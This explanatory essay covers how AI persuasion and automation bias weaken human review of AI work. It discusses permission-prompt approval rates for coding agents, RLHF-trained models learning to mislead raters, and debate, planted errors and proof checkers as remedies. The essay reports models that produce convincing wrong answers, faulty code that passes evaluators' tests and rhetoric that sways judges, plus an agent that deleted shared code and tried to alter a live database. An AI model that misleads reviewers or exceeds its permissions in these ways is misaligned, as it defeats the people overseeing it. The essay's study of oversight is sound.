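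Paying people for correct answers doesn't stop wrong advice from misleading them. Jones and colleagues offered no such payment, which may have made their participants careless, but Shaw and Nave found that wrong advice reduced accuracy even when participants had a financial incentive to be right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know the answer, even when the advice was wrong and correct answers earned money. Admitting ignorance is often the safest response to a doubtful source, but having a ready-made answer seems to make it less attractive.

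Faulty code often fails when someone runs it, but *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, suggests that this feedback can be hard to use. One student said the AI changed so many things at once that it was difficult to tell whether it was on the right track. Another called it an "intelligent gaslighter" because it insisted that it was right. A third couldn't work out a mistake alone but got past it after a different AI model explained it. These individual accounts don't show how common such problems are.

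### Who resists, and what helps

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were harder to mislead in both sets of experiments. In pooled results from the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants one standard deviation higher on this trait were about 4 percentage points less likely to switch to the LLM's answer. Shaw and Nave found that people with higher need for cognition and higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) followed wrong advice less often, and that people who trusted AI more followed it more often.

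Knowing the subject protected people less reliably. In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants who reported knowing more about physics or logic were no harder to persuade, but few claimed advanced knowledge, so the study is weak evidence about experts. In the headline experiment, people who considered themselves well informed were more likely to believe false headlines after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that these people were overconfident. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test made no detectable difference in that experiment, but they were a rough measure because each participant answered only three of the test's questions.

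Readers did respond to faulty logic when a headline was false. Some deceptive explanations gave a reason that, even if true, would not prove the claim. Readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less after these explanations than after logically valid ones, which is about as much as a deceptive explanation had added to belief. For true headlines, faulty logic made no significant difference. Teaching people to spot bad reasoning might help against deception that uses faulty logic, but it would do nothing against a valid argument based on an invented fact.

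Ground-truth feedback had a far larger effect than any of these personal traits. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, it cut the success rate of an always-wrong LLM from 48 to 21 percent, a fall about seven times as large as the difference associated with one standard deviation of need for cognition. Feedback on only four questions was enough, and participants didn't have to find the flaw in any argument. But they got the correct answers immediately, from a source they had good reason to trust. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a diet or a career may wait months for a result, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it.

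## How does trust in machines weaken oversight by human reviewers?

In human oversight, a person reviews a model's outputs or actions and can reject or stop them. This works only if the reviewer notices that something is wrong and sticks to her objection. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants resisted a misleading LLM much better when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Reviewers rarely get such feedback, because a review would have little point if somebody already knew the right answer.

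### Where oversight depends on doubt

Some reviewers approve an AI's actions before it takes them. For example, a coding agent, an LLM that writes software and runs commands on a computer, often asks the user's permission before a risky step. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an agent that works freely inside a restricted area of the computer and needs approval to go outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists serious mistakes by the company's own coding agent, which once misread an instruction and deleted shared versions of a project's code, and once tried to alter a live database.

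Other reviewers check finished work, such as an agent's code or its report on what it did. They have more time, but they may rely on the agent's own account of its work. Raters score the answers used in training, so their mistakes can affect the answers many later users get. An auditor who questions a model before its release is in the position closest to that of Jones's participants. She can press the model on a suspicious answer, but each further reply could also persuade her.

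Lawmakers also rely on human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in both US federal policy and new state legislation on government AI. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

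This duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in July postponed it. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

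Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. For example, a supplier can warn reviewers about over-reliance, but it doesn't decide how many cases each reviewer must handle each day.

### What research on automation bias has found

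Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads people to follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission). A reviewer who overlooks a bug because the agent's report doesn't mention it has made an error of omission, even if every sentence in the report is true.

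The idea of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, is much older than LLMs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies in aviation, medicine and the military, which explained the bias by how people divide their limited attention. On this account, a reviewer may approve a machine's work without checking it properly because she is busy with other tasks, even if she doesn't think highly of the machine. A later review of about 60 studies by Passi and Vorvoreanu found that users tend to adopt AI advice without adequate checking.

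The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds evidence of automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis. The size of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, so no single rate applies to all reviewers. Time pressure may contribute, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, describes the evidence as mixed. People also show the bias when they have only one task, perhaps because the output is hard to verify.

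Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what those policies require. Automation bias persisted even after training and instructions. Green argues that such policies create a false sense of security, because agencies can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that a person oversees it, and then avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. Most of this evidence comes from tools that gave a score or a recommendation and, unlike an LLM, couldn't produce counterarguments when a reviewer objected.

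### What users of coding agents approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and an earlier Anthropic figure was 93 percent. If 99 percent of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent of them, so these rates don't show that anyone was careless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that software built to screen OpenAI's coding agent also approves about 99 percent of the requests it reviews. Measuring carelessness requires checking how often people approve commands they ought to refuse.

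Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that researchers were evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. Part of the decline may reflect which testers got through 50 prompts, rather than fatigue. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Real reviewers may well catch more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, but they would have to catch several times that share to stop most of them.

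A review can fail without persuasion, since nobody argued with these testers and the dangerous command was in plain view. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that users approve commands they don't fully understand because of fatigue, a lack of expertise, or both. Either explanation fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account better than the idea that people have special faith in machines.

People are more critical when they review larger pieces of an agent's work. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual commands. Some of those rejections probably mean only that the user wanted something else. Still, users can judge a plan against their own goals, which they know better than the agent does, while judging a command may require technical knowledge they lack.

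Many users also set up the agent so that it asks for their approval less often or not at all. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file at OpenAI that always allowed the agent to start another copy of itself without restrictions.

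Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports, from an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions behind them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. This approach still depends on their noticing trouble before the agent does something irreversible.

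### Raters who reward what convinces them

Reviewers who rate answers for training can also teach a model to get wrong answers past reviewers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. If raters can't tell correct answers from convincing ones, the model may learn to give convincing answers even when they are wrong.

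Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small LLMs. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. The evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew the programming language. They had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

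| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved their work more often. The question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators ran. Evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

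Chandna, Fluri and Carroll considerably weakened this evidence in a later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that assigned rewards received no passage at all. The LLM therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound correct. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information intentionally, because human evaluation has the same limitation.

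Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups with the full passages and a newer LLM. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. They did find that about a third of the programming model's prompts had also been cut short. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original study shows how strongly ordinary training has this effect.

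The human half of the study still shows what happens to reviewers when a model has learned to be convincing without learning to be right, however that came about. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at a normal pace. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

Raters sometimes don't check an answer even when they could. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that looking up the references is the only way to tell a well-sourced answer from one that merely looks well sourced. This takes a lot of work, and the usual process for collecting preferences doesn't include it.

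### How often would a fault get past a reviewer?

A simple model combines the two ways in which a review can fail. A fault passes if the reviewer never notices it, or if she notices it and the machine talks her out of her objection:

share of faults that pass = (1 − share noticed) + share noticed × share of objections abandoned

Suppose a reviewer notices 70 percent of faults, an illustrative figure, and then drops 48 percent of her objections. The second figure is the rate at which Jones's participants without feedback dropped a correct answer and deferred to an LLM that had been consistently wrong. The share of faults that pass is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.48 ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent. It would be 30 percent if she kept every objection.

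At these rates, better detection may not make up for abandoned objections. A reviewer who notices 90 percent of faults but abandons 48 percent of her objections lets 53 percent of faults through, compared with 47 percent for one who notices 70 percent and abandons 24 percent. With permission prompts, however, Anthropic's testers refused so few dangerous commands that stopping anyone from talking them out of a refusal would have achieved very little.

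A second reviewer catches some of the faults the first one misses, but reviewers tend to miss the same faults because some are harder to see than others. If each reviewer misses 64 percent of faults and they err independently, both miss 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 41 percent (40 percent with the unrounded rate). But suppose half of the faults are well hidden and each reviewer misses 90 percent of those and 37 percent of the rest. One reviewer still misses about 64 percent on average, but two both miss 0.5 × 0.90² + 0.5 × 0.37² ≈ 47 percent, even if they never speak to each other.

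The two reviewers are even less likely to judge independently if a persuasive model talks to both of them. An argument that convinced the first reviewer will probably convince the second, and the model can mention that the first has already approved. In the worst case, the second reviewer approves every fault the first approves, and 64 percent of faults still pass. Having the reviewers debate may not help much, since AI has out-persuaded even champion debaters.

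When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing and border control. Comparing two photographs gives each person some evidence that doesn't depend on the machine's account. Two people who read the same explanation from a model have much less independent evidence, even if they read it separately.

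### Do trained reviewers do better?

The 48 percent figure comes from a small group of people in short conversations, so it is at best a rough guide to professional review. Participants in Jones's first experiment were undergraduates, about 22 years old on average, who talked to the advisor for up to five minutes per question and were told not to look anything up. A professional can run the code, open the source documents or ask for more time. But the students had some protection that reviewers may lack, because their consent form warned them that the study would involve some deception. Someone reviewing a familiar tool has usually seen it do mostly good work.

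Expertise protects reviewers from automation bias less than one might expect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians reading medical images changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestion. This is strong evidence of automation bias because the physicians had already reached the right answer. For that reason, *Stuck on Suggestions* uses the same measure, counting cases where people abandon a correct first judgment for a machine's wrong output.

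These experts received a suggestion, and Wen's evaluators read an answer or a program, but none of them had to defend a correct objection in a conversation with an LLM. The share of correct objections that a trained reviewer would abandon is therefore the least certain number in the model. It could be far below 48 percent if she has strong independent evidence, or higher if the subject is too difficult for her, as it may be when an LLM does work that she couldn't do herself.

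Warnings may help if they are specific. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people exactly what a chatbot would try to persuade them of, its influence fell by about half. Green's finding that automation bias persists despite training and instructions suggests that general advice to be careful does much less. A reviewer who knows that people over-rely on machines still doesn't know which outputs are wrong. Accountability may also reduce the bias, but financial incentives didn't remove it in Wen's study. Evaluators there earned twice as much for a correct judgment about a passage as for an incorrect one, and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

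The ease of checking may matter more than any of these factors. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a cited paper exists, but checking whether an agent chose the right statistical method for a research report may take nearly as long as writing the report.

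### Rejecting sound work

A reviewer can also fail by rejecting correct output. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2025 systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found people rely too little on AI more often than too much. In the paper's own study, people answering questions with an AI's help missed out on correct help in 3.9 percent of cases and followed misleading help in 1.7 percent. These frequencies depend partly on how often the AI is right, since people using an accurate AI have more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

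Experts are also prone to rejecting good advice. Green describes evidence that judges who override an algorithm's advice usually make the decision worse, and Logg and colleagues found that the national security professionals they tested lost accuracy by ignoring advice. Past false alarms also lead people to stop using a machine that works, according to *Trusting the Tool*.

More stubborn reviewers would therefore also keep some mistaken objections that they now abandon. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. She objects to 14 of the faulty ones (70 percent) and, by mistake, to 49 of the 980 sound ones (5 percent). Each output's author then defends it. The table uses the advisors' success rates from the fourth Jones experiment, which were 65 percent when right and 33 percent when wrong for humans, and 78 percent and 63 percent for GPT-5.

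| How the reviewer responds to the defence | Faulty outputs stopped | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Never gives way | 14 | 49 |
| Gives way at the rates for human advisors | 9 | 17 |
| Gives way at the rates for GPT-5 | 5 | 11 |

A reviewer who listens to a human author defend their work avoids about seven false alarms for every extra fault that gets through, compared with only about four when the author is GPT-5. These ratios rest on invented rates of faults and false alarms, and the evidence for a difference between people and LLMs is weak. But if the difference is real, a reviewer learns less from hearing a model defend its work than from hearing a colleague do so.

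With these numbers, the reviewer should consider GPT-5's arguments only if letting a fault through would do less harm than about four needless rejections. That is probably true of awkward wording in a report, but certainly not of a command that would delete a company's customer records.

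## Which forms of oversight depend less on the reviewer's doubt?

An organisation can change what a reviewer sees, what she knows or who else takes part in the review, instead of asking her to be more sceptical. Researchers have tried some of these measures on people judging an AI's work. The evidence for others comes mainly from persuasion experiments, whose participants weren't reviewing anything.

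### Feedback and planted errors

Reviewers rarely get the kind of feedback that protected participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but an organisation can provide some by planting errors. It inserts a mistake into an output known to be sound and adds that output to the reviewer's queue. After she decides, the organisation tells her the error was planted, and it removes the output before anyone uses it.

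Planted errors also show how many errors a reviewer catches. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44 percent of the errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, finding 55 percent of those that were four points off and 29 percent of those that were two points off.

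An organisation can use the catch rate to estimate how many real faults remain:

total real faults ≈ real faults found / share of planted errors caught

If a reviewer catches 44 percent of planted errors and finds 22 real faults, the work probably contains about 50 real faults, and the reviewer missed about 28 of them. But if the catch rate comes from 50 planted errors, its 95 percent interval runs from about 30 to 58 percent, so the total number of real faults could be between 38 and 73.

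The estimate will also be too low if real faults are harder to spot than planted ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two reasons to expect this in AI-generated research. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, and a model's errors may not resemble people's errors. If the reviewer catches real faults only half as often as planted ones, the 22 she found imply a total of about 100. Planting mistakes that models have made should help, although this leaves out the kinds that nobody has caught yet.

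*EduPanel*'s catch rates don't show whether planted errors make people better reviewers. Participants in the Jones experiments received feedback on how reliable their LLM was, but a planted error comes from someone other than the model, so it shows a reviewer only how good her checking is. To learn about the model, she would need someone to investigate a sample of its real outputs thoroughly and report back.

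Planting errors can also test software that reviews other work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that objected to nearly everything would have scored well.

### Recording a judgement first

A reviewer who reads the model's answer first may spend her time looking for reasons to accept it. Cognitive forcing measures interrupt quick acceptance and make people think for themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

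*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that hides the LLM's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 percent. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the LLM or make accountants cling to their own mistakes.

In an early test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on an AI's recommendations more than explanations did. It helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who were also harder to mislead in the Jones experiments. The most effective forms tended to be the most frustrating, which matters if a reviewer has to repeat the procedure a hundred times a day.

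Later results are weaker. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric judgements of violence risk. In the paper's own experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. Participants followed 71.7 percent of the recommendations it steered them towards when they had no protection, and 53.7 percent when separate monitoring software warned them as the tactics appeared. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0 percent, which did not differ significantly from either figure.

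That gives no evidence that forcing helps, but these people were users rather than reviewers, and they wrote their responses after the chatbot had made its case. The Jones experiments are a closer test of judging first, because every participant recorded an answer and a confidence rating before the conversation. Without feedback, nearly half still let an always-wrong LLM talk them out of a correct answer, so recording a judgement isn't enough to protect it in an argument. But an organisation could use the record to find objections that reviewers dropped and have someone else look at them.

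Committing to an answer could also make reviewers hold on to their mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 participants disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58, after accounting for whether the AI was right. If half of the people at confidence 3 switched, 37 percent would switch at confidence 4 and 25 percent at confidence 5. The finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that making reviewers surer of their first answer will lead them to ignore good advice as well as bad.

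### Reading instead of talking

An organisation could give reviewers a fixed output of limited length instead of a chat window, so that the model can't respond to their objections and talk them out of them. The main support for this comes from persuasion experiments. A one-line hint misled far fewer of Jones's participants than a conversation did, and when Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and message length, it lost part of its persuasive effect.

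Experiments with human judges give this measure less support. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers found little difference between judges who could question an AI adviser and those who could only read its argument.

Conversation can also help a reviewer find faults. In the first of Recchia's two studies, 192 people discussed hard questions about law, medicine and an invented language with GPT-3.5, an older LLM. In 72 conversations, they reached the right answer even though the model had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer in conversation. In another 40, people drew out contradictions, worked out the answer by probing the model in different ways, or did both. This method may already be losing its value, since GPT-5 never conceded when it had to defend an answer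 in the Jones experiments.

Some contradictions are visible without any conversation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. It suggests using software to find and highlight these inconsistencies, a method that would work on a fixed text.

A length limit has a clearer justification, because longer explanations in Steyvers's experiments raised people's confidence but not their ability to spot wrong answers. But a short text leaves more out, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a summary can reverse the meaning of its source even if every statement in it comes from that source. It therefore makes sense to limit the length of the model's argument for its work, but give the reviewer the complete code or documents.

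### Telling reviewers what the machine was rewarded for

In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, disclosing a chatbot's persuasive aim reduced its influence far more than labelling it as an AI did. Reviewers could get similar information about a model's training, such as a notice that it was rewarded by raters who had three minutes per answer. That would give reviewers a reason to distrust polished answers and to check whatever a hurried rater would skip.

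This extrapolates from listeners to reviewers, and less specific warnings have done poorly. Users who see a standing disclaimer to verify answers, which *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes as a low-effort measure, still don't know where to look. Recchia's participants knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and many of them deferred to it anyway. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which an explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce an AI's influence on what people chose.

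The timing of a warning may matter too. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, briefing people about manipulative tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, but simple warnings during the conversation did. People who saw those warnings still complied more than half the time. The warnings also didn't make them significantly better at pointing out manipulation, and 80 percent of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. Researchers testing whether a notice works on reviewers should look at what the reviewers approve instead of asking what they noticed.

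Like any warning about a speaker, such a notice could make reviewers discount true claims. It also can't cover habits that the developers don't know their model has learned.

### Debate between two models

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, gives a second model a reason to find the faults that the measures so far leave to the reviewer. Two models receive opposite answers to the same question and argue for them before a human judge, responding to each other over a fixed number of rounds. In some versions, the judge can also question them. After the last round, the judge picks the answer she believes. When developers use debate for training, the winning model gets the reward.

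In a debate, the honest side should have an advantage because a false case has a weak point somewhere, and the opponent only has to find one. Suppose a model claims that a long program is safe. The judge may be unable to check the whole program, but she can check the one line that the opponent says will delete a file. An honest debater can also answer false accusations with evidence, instead of having to keep a false story consistent. This assumes that the judge recognises a flaw when someone shows it to her.

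Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, much as Jones's advisors did. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges were more accurate with debate. With more skilled debaters, debate worked better and consultancy worked worse. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with AI judges when they made the arguing models more persuasive. This strength of debate is unusual because greater persuasiveness would normally make a model harder to oversee.

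The human judges in Khan's experiments answered 88 percent of questions about short stories correctly after reading a debate, compared with 60 percent unaided, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). But the debaters could read the stories and the judges couldn't, so any text from the debaters was likely to help. Experiments without this information gap have not consistently found that debate works better than asking the judge directly.

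### Newer tests with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with AI debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single AI adviser.

When the single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it 51 percent of the time, close to the 48 percent in the Jones experiments. With debate, judges also heard from a model arguing against their answer, but they abandoned only about 15 percent of their correct answers. They also corrected about 45 percent of their wrong ones. (The debate figures are worked out from the shares that Rahman and colleagues report.)

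These rates allow a rough estimate of how many faults would pass. Suppose again that a reviewer notices 70 percent of faults. With a single model defending faulty work, Rahman's judges corrected 19 percent of their wrong answers, so the share that passes is

0.30 × 0.81 + 0.70 × 0.51 ≈ 0.60

With debate, it is

0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.15 ≈ 0.27

The calculation relies on a loose analogy between a reviewer who has noticed a fault and a judge whose first answer was right. Rahman's debaters also had reference sources to cite. Still, with debate, judges kept more of their correct answers and gave up more of their wrong ones than they did when a lone adviser was misleading them.

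A newer paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested statements about little-known technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides and a limit of 100 words per turn. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options, so part of its gain may have been a return to the average, and it ended only modestly above chance.

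Carro and colleagues also tested ways to combine several judges. Weighting the judges' votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. An organisation with several reviewers should probably have them vote separately. Replacing those reviewers with AI judges looks riskier, because debate did not reliably help the AI judges in this study and sometimes made them less accurate.

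### Can rhetoric win a debate?

A debater could win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of being right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people who read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or keep returning to an early impression. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval, 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. Longer arguments had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but none of the four tactics had a significant effect on its own.

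The experiment may overstate the danger. When the researchers rewrote one side, they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never got to point out a new fallacy or object to the jargon. They also kept only debates in which the rewriting had swayed at least one AI judge. On the other hand, the debaters couldn't invent evidence, which a deceptive model might do.

People were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. This gap would be a serious flaw in debate if speaking order caused it. But each of the four stories was debated in only one order, and the two in which the true culprit was accused first may have been easier. Future experiments could settle this by running every debate in both orders.

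Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Asking judges to list the evidence before they decide might help, although better judges may just be more likely to mention physical evidence.

Debate also takes time. Rahman's sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so reviewing 1,000 outputs this way would take more than 180 hours. Debate may also work less well with stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but success rates in all four fell as the system became stronger.

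### Checks that no argument can sway

Some checks give the same result however well the model argues. A programmer can run code on inputs for which she knows the right output. Proof-checking software such as Lean confirms that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the ones before. A clerk can look up a cited court case to see whether it exists.

Checks that don't depend on the reviewer's doubt would catch faults that qualified people miss. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a filing that cited non-existent cases. The lawyer who filed it missed them, and so did the trial court, whose order relied on them until an appeal court set it aside. Peer reviewers for leading conferences have also missed made-up references. A search for each citation would have caught these errors without anyone needing a better sense of when to doubt an AI.

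Omissions are much harder to check for than inventions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that a lawyer can compare an invented quotation with the record, but nothing in a draft points to an important case it leaves out, so she can find the omission only by redoing the research. Omissions may also be more common. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of clinical summaries in which LLMs invented something in 1.47 percent of cases and left something out in 3.45 percent. The seven planted errors that none of Litvak's AI reviewers caught were all omissions. A list of required contents can help with foreseeable gaps, such as a patient's allergies, if somebody writes it before seeing the summary.

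Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues note that incomplete automatic checks can accept work that fails at the intended task, as the evaluators' tests often did in Wen's study. Even after a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, a person still has to judge whether that statement means what everyone thinks it means.

Looking things up helps less when the reviewer has to decide what counts as confirmation. In Recchia's second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 hard questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions, and the freelancers were 73 to 74 percent accurate after their research. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became surer whenever they found support for any of the model's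 claims. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and also averaged 73 percent. Two of them did better than all 106 freelancers, though the group was too small to support firm conclusions.

To take judgement out of a lookup, the reviewer has to decide in advance what result would count against the answer. This is easy for a citation, but for a choice between two surgical treatments it may require the expertise she lacks.

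### How the measures compare

| Measure | What it acts on | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and planted errors | Misplaced confidence in the model or in one's own checking | Feedback from persuasion experiments; planted errors measured on expert reviewers | Making realistic errors |
| Recording a judgement first | Accepting an answer without thinking | AI-assisted decisions, with mixed results | Time, frustration, stubbornness |
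| Fixed and shorter output | Being talked out of an objection | Mostly persuasion experiments | Fewer chances to probe; more left out |
| Disclosing what training rewarded | Missing the speaker's slant | Persuasion and user experiments | True claims lose weight too |
| Debate | Missing a fault and hearing only one side | Human judges, mostly positive results | About 11 minutes per claim; open to rhetoric |
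| Tests, proof checkers and lookups | Reliance on the model's argument | Cases in which human review failed | Covers only what someone can specify |

The measures can work together because they address different weaknesses. A reviewer could run the tests, record her own view on any questions they don't settle, and then read a short debate about those questions.

### When doubt discards good advice

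Measures that make reviewers harder to persuade can also lead them to reject more sound work, which is a serious drawback if the model is usually right. Participants in Recchia's first study answered 71 percent of questions correctly after talking to the model. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting the answer the model gave when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. This typically happened when the AI alone was better than the people alone.

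*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can reject much of the good advice an AI gives them. It reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions about matters such as skin lesions and faked videos. People adopted the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time when it correctly contradicted their first judgement, and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when it wrongly contradicted a correct one.

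The people in Berger's data resisted AI advice far more than Jones's participants did, and the type of advice may explain much of the difference. Berger's data came from AIs that gave a label or a probability, while Jones's LLM gave arguments for its answers. If the type of advice does explain the difference, preventing a reviewer from conversing with the AI could make someone who defers too easily start ignoring good advice.

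Berger and colleagues propose avoiding both problems by hiding the AI's answer from the people who judge the case. A person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this method by pairing people from the existing data, and it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

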